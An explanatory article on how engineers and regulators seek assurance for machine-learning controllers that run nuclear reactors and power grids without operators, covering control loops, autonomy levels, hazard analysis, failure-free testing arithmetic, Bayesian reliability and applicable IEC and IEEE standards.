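# Assuring machine-learning controllers that run nuclear reactors and other energy systems without an operator

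## What a learned controller is and where it sits in an energy plant

A learned controller is a control program that gets its rule for choosing actions from machine learning. Engineers supply data or a simulator and a training procedure fits the rule, whereas an ordinary controller follows a rule that an engineer wrote. Both take in measurements and adjust something in the plant, such as a valve, a control rod or a battery's output, to keep some quantity where the plant needs it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) draws a similar contrast between coding a program with specific instructions and training an algorithm on data until it recognises patterns.

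The difference between a written control rule and a learned one matters most when no operator is present. People can check a written rule line by line before using it in a plant, but they can't check a learned one that way. Because a wrong action can damage a reactor core or black out a region, anyone who wants to run a learned controller unattended needs other grounds for confidence in it.

### The control loop and the layers around it

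A reactor makes heat from a chain reaction in which neutrons split uranium nuclei, which release more neutrons. Control rods absorb neutrons, so pushing a rod into the core slows the reaction and pulling it out speeds the reaction up. To hold the power steady, the controller subtracts an instrument's reading of the power from the set point, which is the power the operators want. It converts the difference, called the error, into a rod movement. A motor moves the rod, the power changes, and the cycle repeats.

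A common written rule for the conversion is proportional-integral control:

rod withdrawal = K₁ × error + K₂ × running total of the error

Here the withdrawal is measured from the position at which the chain reaction just sustains itself. Suppose the set point is 100 kilowatts, the instrument reads 98, and K₁ is half a millimetre per kilowatt. The first term withdraws the rod by one millimetre. In a low-power reactor, the power keeps climbing while the rod is withdrawn, so the rod has to return before the power overshoots. The rule therefore reduces the withdrawal to half a millimetre at 99 kilowatts and to zero at 100. If the fuel warms and the balance position slowly drifts, the first term alone would leave the power slightly below the set point permanently, but the running total of the error gradually closes the gap. An engineer chooses K₁ and K₂ and can calculate from them whether the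 loop will settle or swing back and forth.

A learned controller replaces that formula with a neural network, which may take dozens of measurements as inputs and computes the rod movement. The instrument, the motor and the rod stay the same.

Loops like this one make up the plant control system, which handles routine operation. A separate protection system shuts the reactor down rapidly (a scram) when a measured value passes a limit, whatever the controller is doing at the time. *Transformational Challenge Reactor Autonomous Control System Framework and Key Enabling Technologies* (Cetiner and Ramuhalli, 2019), an Oak Ridge National Laboratory design study for a very small reactor, lists the two as distinct subsystems of a typical plant, with data communication as a third. Operators oversee this equipment. They choose set points, take the plant through start-up and shutdown, and deal with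 whatever the equipment cannot.

Cetiner and Ramuhalli planned to use already approved components for anything with a safety function and to allow more advanced methods only in the plant control system. A learned controller most naturally goes there too, backed by an ordinary protection system.

That arrangement is an example of defence in depth, which means having several independent layers of protection so that no single failure leads to an accident. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators, endorses this practice for AI because nobody should rely exclusively on one layer, however robust. For example, a scram stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, so designers give the core several routes for shedding heat, even though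 only the route through the turbine earns money.

The layers' value depends on their independence. If the controller and the protection system rely on the same sensor, a fault in that sensor can defeat both. Operators can also fail as a layer. The three regulators warn that people who see an AI system work well for long enough may stop monitoring it and so no longer back it up.

Grids have comparable layers. Relays disconnect faulty lines and generators, and dispatchers supervise from control rooms. But a grid has no counterpart to the scram, because switching everything off would cause a blackout, which the protection exists to prevent.

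### Automation and autonomy

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC define automation as acting on a specific task by prescriptive rules set in advance. Their example is the protection system, which they do not count as autonomous even though it acts without waiting for a person. Their definition of autonomy covers responses to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before the system went into service.

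Autonomy also comes in degrees. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* summarises a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) scale on which level 0 means no AI. At levels 1 and 2, people make the decisions and AI assists or augments their judgement. At level 3 the machine makes decisions under human supervision, and at level 4 it makes them with no human intervention. An older NRC scale for automation also ends in "autonomous operation", but a person can still step in at that level. "Autonomous" can therefore describe a plant with or without a human backup, and anyone reading a vendor's claim needs to know which is meant.

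Autonomy does not require machine learning. Cetiner and Ramuhalli preferred a finite state machine for their reactor, which they judged easier to test and qualify. A finite state machine is a fixed list of operating modes with written conditions for moving from one to the next. Much of their design is automation by the regulators' definition, although they call it autonomous control.

Once engineers finish training a learned controller and freeze its network, its response to every possible input is fixed, as with a written rule. But no one chose those responses or has looked at more than a tiny share of them.

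### How training produces a controller

A neural network is a long calculation carried out by units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Training starts from random weights. The training program runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from what it should be, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. It repeats this over thousands or millions of examples.

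In supervised learning, every training example comes with its right answer. The IAEA describes a network of this general kind that predicts how much moisture the steam in a boiling water reactor will carry towards the turbine. Plants use the forecasts when they plan fuel reloads. Engineers could build a controller the same way, by training a network to reproduce the control rod movements that skilled operators made in recorded situations. The network would lack examples of situations missing from the records, and the logs of a well-run plant contain very few emergencies.

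Reinforcement learning needs no right answers. The engineer writes a reward, a score for how well things are going, and the training program tries actions and strengthens whatever tends to raise the total score over a run. For the power loop the reward at each moment might be:

reward = −(power − set point)² − c × (rod movement)²

The first term penalises being off target, the second penalises wear on the rod drive, and c sets their relative weight. Without the second term, training may well produce a controller that constantly jerks the rod back and forth for a trivial gain in accuracy. A requirement affects the learned rule only if it appears in the reward or in a separate constraint. The method also needs an enormous number of trials, many of which go badly, so engineers run it in a simulator, and the simulator's errors can carry over into the controller.

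Both methods are likely to perform worse as conditions move away from those in the training data, a weakness the IAEA notes. Engineers therefore specify an operating envelope, the set of plant states and conditions for which they have designed and tested the controller.

Learned controllers often appear alongside digital twins. A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant that uses the plant's measurements to estimate or predict its state. The twin of PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana, receives sensor readings in real time, according to Modern Power Systems' *The first nuke experiments of their kind in the USA*.

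Lin, Athe and colleagues (2020), in *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System*, built a system of several digital twins that advises a reactor's operator. A diagnosis twin estimated quantities that they assumed no sensor could measure directly, such as the peak temperature at the centre of the fuel. Another twin listed the feasible control actions, a prognosis twin forecast the result of each, and a last one ranked the actions. They tested the system only on a simulator, using an accident in which a reactor lost coolant flow. Within the conditions covered in training, its recommendations kept the peak fuel temperature below the safety criterion. As a check for conditions outside that range, the system alerts the operator and recommends a scram if the plant's measured state drifts too far from the forecast.

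### Assurance and the problem of the unreadable rule

Assurance means justified confidence that a system will behave as required, together with the work that produces that confidence. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. For the power loop, the claim might be that the controller never drives the reactor above 105 per cent of its rated power while the plant runs between half and full output. Engineers would split this into smaller claims about the sensors, the network's outputs and the protection system behind it, and support each with tests, proofs or operating records. Trustworthiness is the degree to which the evidence supports the claim that the system will work as expected, across attributes such as safety, security and reliability.

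Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) stress in *Assured Autonomy*, a report from a series of US workshops, that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, including its assumptions about the environment and possible faults. If those change, the argument may no longer hold. They also conclude that autonomous systems call for a major rethink of assurance, because they are more complex than anything for which engineers have established methods.

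Developers of ordinary safety software write down requirements, derive a design, write code, and keep a record linking each line of code to the requirement it serves. A reviewer can follow these links in both directions to look for requirements that haven't been implemented and code that serves no requirement.

A modest network with ten inputs, two layers of 64 units and one output may run on a program twenty lines long, with every line traceable to a requirement to multiply and add. The network's behaviour is determined by 4,929 fitted numbers. No single number corresponds to "do not withdraw the rod when power is above the set point", and if that property holds, it results from thousands of them together. A reviewer could therefore approve every line of the code and learn almost nothing about what the rod will do.

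The IAEA notes that developers of deep networks, which have many layers, must rely on indirect methods such as measuring performance. This may limit the networks' use where a plant needs formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated range. In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC saw no existing method for quantifying the failure probability of an AI component, and they thought testing alone could not provide significant assurance for most AI systems. They suggested that the surrounding architecture may have to provide the required confidence if the component cannot, and did not conclude that AI must stay out of nuclear plants.

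### Why plant owners want autonomy

Much of the motive for running a plant without an operator is to save money. Keeping one control-room seat occupied day and night takes about five full-time employees, after allowing for leave and training. Their wages are a small expense for a station that sells a thousand megawatts, but a microreactor may sell only a few. Microreactors are a class of very small reactor for which US regulators have proposed a dedicated rule, and they may be at mines or Arctic settlements where staff are hard to recruit whatever the pay. Cetiner and Ramuhalli saw autonomy as a way to deploy such reactors at remote sites with little operator support.

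A related idea is for staff in one control room to monitor several reactors at once from hundreds or thousands of miles away. Stylianos Chatzidakis, who works with PUR-1, described this arrangement in Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*. One person cannot steer several reactors by hand at once, so the arrangement depends on the reactors needing little attention.

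Owners also want reactors to raise and lower their output as wind, sunshine and consumption change. Each change requires extra control work, and with several units, an operator or controller must also divide the change among them. Kochunas, Shen and others presented a method for autonomous control of this kind at the American Nuclear Society's 2025 conference on plant instrumentation, as listed in *NPIC&HMIT 2025*.

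Learned controllers are attractive on the grid because they can act faster than operators. When a large generator fails, frequency starts to fall at once, and operators have only seconds before relays begin disconnecting customers. Conventional automation already handles the fastest responses, but learned control is attractive where thousands of batteries and solar installations have to act together and nobody can write a good rule for every combination.

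Cetiner and Ramuhalli argue that autonomy can also improve safety, because a machine can respond to an abnormal event faster than a crew can. They add that badly developed autonomy brings its own risks.

Some officials have discussed AI control well beyond remote microreactors. According to *Atoms for Algorithms*, US nuclear official Rian Bahran showed a slide with a forecast of less than five per cent human intervention during normal operation of future AI-controlled plants. A critic quoted in the article called the slides' claims "quite concerning".

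### What is in use at the end of 2026

Most of the AI now used in nuclear plants gives advice or handles documents. The Markup's *Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant* (April 2025) described an early case at Diablo Canyon in California, which used AI to help comply with regulations. The practice then spread quickly, and in August 2026 the company Atomic Canyon and three industry groups opened the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the whole US fleet, as Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported. One part answers plain-language questions using regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*.

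Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), citing IEEE Spectrum, reports that by October most of the 94 US reactors had taken up an offer of AI in some form. It also says that NIVA and a competing product from the company Nuclearn report to humans and are kept out of plant operations. High adoption of nuclear AI is therefore very weak evidence that reactors use learned controllers.

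Other tools are used closer to reactor operation but do not control the reactor. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Blue Wave recognized with IAEA innovation award*, Blue Wave AI Labs shared the award with the plant owners Constellation and Southern Nuclear for their joint work on software that forecasts how close a boiling water reactor will run to its thermal limits. In China, commercial plants use a decision-support system called Fuxi for tasks that include maintenance decisions and inspection rounds in the main control room. In the Chinese developer's proposed plant design, the emergency and management AI systems receive plant data through one-way links, so they can advise but cannot send commands back.

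An AI system that only gives advice and controls no equipment can still affect safety. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of a system that analyses turbine maintenance records and recommends dropping some maintenance tasks. The turbine then trips more often, each trip can force a reactor shutdown, and the protection system has to act more often than its designers intended.

Learned systems that move reactor equipment are still experimental. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (July 2026) announced a test in which a control loop that included a reinforcement learning model adjusted PUR-1's power from another U.S. state. The reactor's own safety systems could override the loop.

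## Deciding what the controller may do and how reliable it must be

An assurance case has to state a claim before presenting evidence for it. For a learned controller, the claim has to cover the controller's function, its authority over equipment, its operating envelope and the consequences if it fails. For example, a load-following controller raises and lowers a reactor's output as electricity demand changes. Its owner might claim that power never passes 105 per cent while the plant runs between half and full output. The owner also has to state that the controller moves one control rod at a limited speed to follow a schedule, and that the claim assumes every power detector is working. If the controller fails, power departs from the schedule and the protection system may have to scram the reactor.

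The controller's authority needs to be defined with particular care. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by the British consultancy Adelard for the UK nuclear regulator ONR, distinguishes systems that give information, give advice, have limited control or have full autonomy. Limited control might mean moving a single actuator, or changing a setting up to a preset limit. Full autonomy means planning sequences of actions across several systems that affect one another. A controller that moves one rod with nobody watching does not fit this scale well, because its actions are limited but Adelard expects an operator to be able to veto a system with limited control.

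Adelard wants the envelope to include how often each condition occurs, as well as upper and lower limits, because a network tends to perform best in the conditions that make up most of its training data. A controller trained mostly near full power may do worse at 55 per cent, even though that is within its limits.

Adelard also points out that an AI component will get some inputs wrong and so will fail any requirement that allows no exceptions. A requirement such as "never above 105 per cent" therefore needs either a proof that it always holds or a numerical limit on how often it may be broken. That limit depends on the consequences of breaking it.

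### The four regions

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC sort AI systems into four regions by how autonomous they are and how much a failure would affect safety or security. Regions 1 and 2 hold systems whose failure has minimal or no impact, with the more autonomous ones in region 2. Regions 3 and 4 hold systems whose failure could have a significant impact. In region 3 people can verify an output before anyone acts on it, while in region 4 they may not have time.

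| Example | Consequence of a wrong output | Time to check it first? | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance adviser for the turbine | Little direct effect on safety | Yes | 1, or 3 if it also advises on safety equipment |
| Load-following controller | Power off schedule, extra work for the protection system | No | 4, unless the owner can justify 2 |
| Protection algorithm | The reactor may not shut down when it should | No | 4 |
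| Grid voltage controller | From poor voltage on a few streets to a regional blackout | No | 2 for a small local network, 4 for a main transmission grid |

The regulators list "AI-optimised control and protection algorithms" as possible region 4 uses, so it is sensible to start by placing the load-following controller in region 4. An owner who wants to place it in region 2 would have to show that the protection system can handle anything the controller can do. The regulators' paper does not cover grids, but its definitions can be applied to them. The same voltage-control software could fall in either region, depending on how much of the network it can affect.

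A region 4 system must work properly or have more robust equipment behind it to handle its failures. The chart does not show how to measure the risk, and the regulators do not claim that it does.

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) extends the chart to include whether failures can be detected. If a function significantly affects safety, Adelard rates the risk as medium when ordinary monitors or operators can detect failures and high when they can't. For example, a controller driving the rod to one end of its travel would be noticed immediately, but one holding power one per cent too high because it had learned to rely on a drifting detector might not be noticed for months. Adelard leaves failure frequency out of this rating because it may be hard to determine for a learning algorithm.

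Most practice remains well short of region 4. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found only limited examples of AI in operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety functions. Both of its trial cases used AI to interpret images. ONR wants to move gradually towards uses with more autonomy and more serious consequences.

### From a region to unsafe control actions

The owner can use a region to judge how worried to be, but needs hazard analysis to identify what to prevent. One method that suits controllers is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Analysts list the losses they want to avoid and the plant states that could lead to them. They draw the control loops, showing who or what commands each piece of equipment and what feedback it returns. Then, for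 each command, they ask how giving it or not giving it could put the plant in a dangerous state.

| How the command goes wrong | Load-following controller | Grid voltage controller |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | Does not insert the rod as power passes the set point | Does not act as midday solar output pushes voltage up |
| Given when unsafe | Withdraws the rod while a faulty detector reads low | Raises voltage on a line already near its upper limit |
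| Given too early, too late or out of order | Withdraws the rod before coolant flow has risen to match | Switches in equipment to correct a dip that has already passed |
| Continues too long or stops too soon | Keeps withdrawing because power lags behind the rod | Drains the batteries before the evening peak |

The analysts next ask how each entry could happen. The controller might withdraw the rod on a false low reading because its training data contained no readings from faulty detectors, or because the reward penalised only low power. Each answer leads to a testable requirement, such as "the controller must not withdraw the rod while the power detectors disagree by more than two per cent".

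STPA suits learned controllers because it starts from the controller's commands, so analysts can list dangerous rod movements without knowing which weights would produce them. But Adelard warns that an opaque model undermines any claim to have found every hazard. If the model has limited control, analysts can at least list the kinds of wrong output, such as values that are too high or too low, though they won't know when to expect one. If it has full autonomy, Adelard thinks analysts are unlikely to be able to identify every possible sequence of actions.

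Adelard recommends modelling the system in several ways, including a control-loop model of the kind STPA uses, an analysis of operators' tasks and a map of the supply chain. Analysts can then challenge each model with prompts such as "more", "less" and "other", as chemical engineers do in a hazard and operability study. Adelard thinks it is still a research question how far such techniques work for AI.

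### Setting a reliability target

The right measure of reliability depends on what the system does. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) recommends using the failure rate for a system that actively controls something dangerous. For a system that acts only when something goes wrong in another system, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, it recommends the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the system fails when called on.

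Engineers work out the target from what the whole plant can tolerate:

accident frequency = frequency of demands × probability of failure on demand

Suppose the owner will accept one unprotected surge in power per 100,000 years and expects one demand on the protection system every ten years. The protection system may then fail on at most one demand in 10,000. If demands came every year, the limit would be one in 100,000.

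Some industries require far higher reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

The obvious way to show that a system meets its target is to run it many times and see whether it fails. Suppose it fails on each demand with probability p, and the result of one demand has no bearing on the next. It survives one demand with probability 1 − p, and n demands in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants confidence C that the true failure probability is below p needs so many demands that a system as bad as p would get through them all with a probability of only 1 − C:

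(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For 99 per cent confidence, n is about 4,600 at p = 0.001 and about 46,000 at p = 0.0001. When p is small, n is very close to 4.6/p, so a target ten times stricter takes about ten times as many demands. The 99 per cent means that a system with a failure probability of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in a hundred, not that this particular system has a 99 per cent chance of being good enough.

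If each demand is a ten-minute plant disturbance, 46,000 of them would take about 320 days to run one after another. Simulators can run many at once, but no owner would subject a real reactor to that many disturbances. By the same reasoning, a controller that works continuously must run without a dangerous failure for a time equal to 4.6 divided by the target failure rate. Showing a rate below one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours would take 460,000 hours, or more than 50 years at a single plant.

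A failure during the test lengthens it. If the team leaves the system unchanged, one failure in about 6,600 demands still supports a claim of 0.001 at 99 per cent confidence. If the team repairs the system, it is strictly a new system, and the team must start counting demands again.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average wait would be more than a million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

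They also considered finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six successive versions. If that trend continued, reaching one failure per billion hours would require removing 17 bugs. Even for a slow program that handles one input a minute, with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use, finding the last bug would take 42 years.

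Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by another route. They asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe after a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Their answer is that it survives a further t hours with probability

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean year, then, the odds of a second clean year are only even.

These results show that testing alone cannot support aviation-grade claims. It could still support modest ones, since a simulator can easily run a few thousand demands. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes a similar problem in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. The standard recommends statistical testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

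### Which assumptions a learned controller breaks

The formula holds only if the demands are independent and typical of real use, the system stays the same throughout, and testers recognise every failure. It also treats p as constant. With a learned controller, some of these assumptions are much harder to satisfy than others.

A controller that reads its instruments ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, but these don't count as 864,000 independent tests, because each reading closely resembles the one before and partly results from the controller's last action. A whole disturbance, from start to finish, should count as one demand. The tests must also include different kinds of demand in the same proportions as in service. Littlewood and Strigini stress that this requirement applies to all software, because the same program can be reliable at one site and unreliable at another.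 It is harder to meet for a learned controller, because small shifts, such as an ageing sensor, can change its performance. Tests run on a simulator also share its mistakes, so even 46,000 tests may all contain the same one.

The assumption that the system does not change holds for a frozen network until someone retrains it, and never holds for a controller that keeps learning in service. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a repair affects only certain functions and repeat only the relevant tests. Adelard notes that retraining can change a network's behaviour on any input, including inputs unrelated to the fault, and that even the order of the training data can matter. Every update therefore resets the count to zero.

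Whether each test result can be checked perfectly depends on the claim being tested. A script can check whether power passed 105 per cent in every simulated run, and this is no harder for a learned controller than for any other. A script often can't check whether the controller chose the best rod movement, because nobody knows what the best movement was. Adelard expects most tests of AI to need a person to review each case, which rules out running tens of thousands of tests. Claims about staying inside a limit are therefore much easier to support with numbers than claims about good judgement.

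### Using what is known before the test

The formula does not use any existing knowledge of the system, though developers usually have some, for instance from proofs or earlier versions. Assessors can include this knowledge by using Bayesian statistics. They state their belief about the failure probability before seeing any results (the prior), then update it as results come in.

A carelessly chosen prior can largely determine the conclusion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who needs a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand. That person has to more or less believe, before testing starts, that the system meets the million-hour figure.

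Conservative Bayesian inference tries to limit the harm that a poorly chosen prior can do. Assessors state only part of their prior belief, such as being 90 per cent confident that the failure probability is below some value. The method then uses the most pessimistic of all the priors that fit that statement. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) explains the approach, which was developed for safety-critical software. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) applies it to neural networks, taking the partial statement from work done during development and adding operating data.

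Suppose assessors are 90 per cent confident before testing that the failure probability is at most 0.00001, and they want to be 99 per cent confident that it is no more than 0.0001. The worst prior puts the 90 per cent exactly at 0.00001 and the other 10 per cent just above 0.0001, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n failure-free demands, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = 0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

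With this method, assessors reach 99 per cent confidence after about 26,600 demands, compared with 46,000 under the simple formula. If they start at 50 per cent confidence, they need about 51,000, so the method reduces testing only for people who already have good reason to be confident.

Such reasons are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that after n successes in n similar projects, someone who began with no opinion should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer would need eight successes in eight projects to reach 90 per cent, and each project must have been shown to meet the same target. Learned reactor control is still experimental, so no developer has that record. Any strong prior would have to come from other evidence, such as a proof about the network.

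### The dispute over quantifying AI failure

Methods for estimating an AI component's chance of failure existed in 2024, so the statement by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC that year that nobody had one was wrong if taken literally. The conservative Bayesian framework for neural networks, for example, was already four years old.

*Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning* (2020) proposes adding a generalisation bound to the error measured in tests. The bound is a statistical allowance for how much worse the network may do on new data from the same source. These bounds tend to be large. With 46,000 test cases and 99 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, adds about 0.007, which is 70 times a target error rate of 0.0001.

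*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) borrows a formula from a technical specification for safety-critical sensors. It treats the network's output as a noisy reading and calculates how often the noise would push that output into a dangerous range. This works if the errors are spread smoothly around the right answer. Adelard describes AI outputs as full of edge cases and unexpected artefacts, which suggests the errors often won't be spread that way.

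Attempts have continued since the regulators' statement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) estimates a component's failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (demands + 2)

so 4,600 clean demands give about 0.0002. The formula comes from a prior that treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which the framework considers generally conservative because its average is one half. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* warns that the same prior can be dangerously optimistic. The warning is the better guide for strict targets. An even spread puts nearly all the doubt on terrible systems, which a few tests rule out, and hardly any on systems that only just miss the target.

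*Evaluating the reliability of machine-learning-based predictions* concerns predictions used in the instrumentation and control systems of nuclear plants.

Existing methods do produce reliability figures, but no one has shown that a learned controller in a real plant meets their assumptions, especially the assumption that test conditions match those in service. The regulators' statement is correct if it means that no method yet gives a figure a safety case could rely on. Adelard's 2026 report for ONR supports this narrower reading. It judges that an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software, whether measured per demand or per year. It also warns against using the confidence score that some networks attach to their outputs as a probability in reliability calculations.

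### Claiming reliability for the whole system

The regulators' own reply is to look for reliability in the surrounding architecture. *Safe AI* (2022) sets out the logic by separating a faulty component from a failure of the whole system. If the component is the only possible cause of a system failure, then

P(system fails) = P(system fails, given a faulty component) × P(component is faulty)

An assessor who knows nothing about the component can set the last term to 1. The system's safety then depends only on how well it survives a faulty component, which may be determined by conventional equipment whose reliability is well understood. For the load-following controller, this protection comes from the protection system and perhaps from fixed limits on rod movement.

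The owner still has to show that the controller doesn't trigger the protection system too often. Suppose the protection system fails on one demand in 10,000. If the controller causes a demand every ten years, an accident follows once in 100,000 years on average. If it causes one every week, the average interval drops to about 190 years. A limit on the rate of demands is much easier to test, however. Showing less than one demand a year with 99 per cent confidence takes 4.6 years of operation without a demand, and several identical plants could combine their operating time if their conditions were comparable.

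The calculation also assumes that the protection system is as reliable against the controller's mistakes as against ordinary faults. This needs checking, because a learned controller might push the plant into a combination of power, flow and rod position that the protection system's designers never considered. Butler and Finelli show how much can depend on whether failures are independent. They imagined three versions of a program that run once a second and vote on each output. Each version is wrong once in a million runs. The chance of the vote going wrong within an hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as one in a hundred if they don't.

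Even if limits keep a learned controller safe, the owner has to show that it does the job better than a conventional one would. Adelard observes that a random number generator could also be safe inside tight enough limits, and UK law requires owners to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

The reply fails for a learned protection algorithm unless another protection system backs it up, in which case the claim rests mostly on that second system. A grid voltage controller is an intermediate case, because disconnecting equipment to protect it may also cut off the customers the controller serves. Its owner therefore needs a fallback that keeps the power on, such as a conventional voltage controller that can take over, and must also set a reliability target for the handover.

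## Finding which standards apply and where they stop

Technical standards set much of the work an owner must do to show that a controller meets its reliability target. Engineers wrote most of these standards for software that people design and code. An owner who wants to use a learned controller therefore needs to do a gap analysis, listing the standards that apply and marking each requirement as one the controller can meet, can meet only in some other way, or can't meet. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) did something similar for machine-learning vision systems, comparing their characteristics with the requirements for digital control equipment in nuclear plants.

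The load-following controller is a useful test case because it affects safety without being a safety system. In this example, its developers trained it by reinforcement learning and froze the network before installing it.

### Which standards cover the controller

IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, distinguishes the control system that runs a process from the safety-related systems that keep it safe. An owner can treat the load-following controller as part of the control system only if the dangerous failure rate claimed for it is no lower than one per 100,000 hours, or about one in 11 years of continuous running. A claim of one demand on the protection system every ten years is just within this limit. The owner must also support the claimed rate with data, identify the reasonably foreseeable dangerous failures, and keep the controller independent of the protection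 system. If the safety case needs demands to be rarer than the limit allows, the controller becomes a safety-related system and the whole standard applies to it.

Nuclear plants mostly use IEC 61508 through nuclear-specific standards. IEC 61513 adapts it to a plant's instrumentation and control systems as a whole. IEC 60880 covers the software for category A functions, such as a scram, which have the main role in preventing serious accidents. A load-following controller would more likely be in category B or C, depending on whether the plant has another means of staying within the limits its safety analysis assumes. A less demanding standard, IEC 62138, covers software in those categories.

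In the United States, the standard IEEE 7-4.3.2, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers computers in nuclear safety systems but doesn't directly cover controllers outside them. Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues (2023), in *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, found that the US regulatory framework does not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, but that an AI system must meet the requirements for instrumentation and control because it runs on a digital platform. They expect few or no restrictions on components without safety significance, unless those components can affect a safety system.

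The load-following controller can do that because it moves a control rod. US design criteria for light-water reactors require the protection system to prevent fuel damage after any single malfunction of the equipment that controls the chain reaction, such as an accidental rod withdrawal. Analysts usually study a rod that withdraws steadily at full speed. A learned controller could instead make a long series of small, plausible movements, so its owner has to show that the existing analysis covers those too.

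The strictest standards may therefore not apply to this controller. They are still the natural benchmark for a system in region 4 of the regulators' chart, and they would apply in full to a learned protection algorithm.

| Standard | What it requires | What a frozen network can supply | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Techniques for each stage of software development, stricter for more critical functions | Reviewed run-time code, test results, version control | A link from each requirement to the part of the network that meets it |
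| IEC 61513 | A specified role for each system, and an architecture that limits shared failures | Defined inputs, outputs and limits, and separation from the protection system | A complete description of how it will behave in every plant state |
| IEC 60880 | Simple, predictable software that independent reviewers can understand | Short code with fixed memory and running time | Logic that a reviewer can read |
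| IEEE 7-4.3.2 | Independent checking of each development stage, control of changes, and isolation from other systems | Records of every version, and isolated data links | A design and code that reviewers can compare, because training replaces both |

### What IEC 61508 says about AI

Many engineers believe that IEC 61508 rules out AI. *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises the standard as not recommending AI above safety integrity level 1 and as neutral at level 1. The levels run from 1 to 4. A level 1 system that acts on demand may fail once in every 10 to 100 demands, and a level 4 system once in every 10,000 to 100,000.

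That summary omits part of the wording. The full entry, in Part 3 of the standard, is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", and it appears in a table of software architecture techniques, near error-detecting codes and automatic retries. It concerns programs that use AI to correct faults while they run, not networks that choose rod movements. "Not recommended" is also weaker than a ban, because a developer can still use the technique by justifying it and getting the assessor's agreement.

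This narrower reading still doesn't clear a learned controller for use. Part 3 has many other tables, and those are harder for a network to satisfy than the one entry that mentions AI.

The entry may change, because it is under review for future editions, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). A 2025 IEC draft of Part 4, which contains the definitions, shows that the wider revision is under way. Rail engineers have a similar problem with a broader entry in their software standard, headed "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning". A draft amendment to *Railway Applications* would clarify that the table containing this entry is mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and doesn't strictly apply to support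 tools.

### Traceable requirements

Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends tracing in both directions, from the safety requirements through the design to the tests and back again. TR 5469 reviews the standard's tables row by row and judges most of the tracing rows applicable to AI. Its main reservation concerns the first step, because some tasks are hard to specify. It gives the example of detecting every pedestrian on a road, which would require developers to define everything that counts as a pedestrian, including someone in a wheelchair.

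A load-following controller is easier to specify because its requirements concern measured quantities. The requirement "Do not withdraw the rod while the power detectors disagree by more than two per cent" is precise, and developers can link it directly to a set of tests. But they cannot trace it to specific weights in the network, or trace those weights back to it, because no single weight in a network like the small one described earlier corresponds to a requirement.

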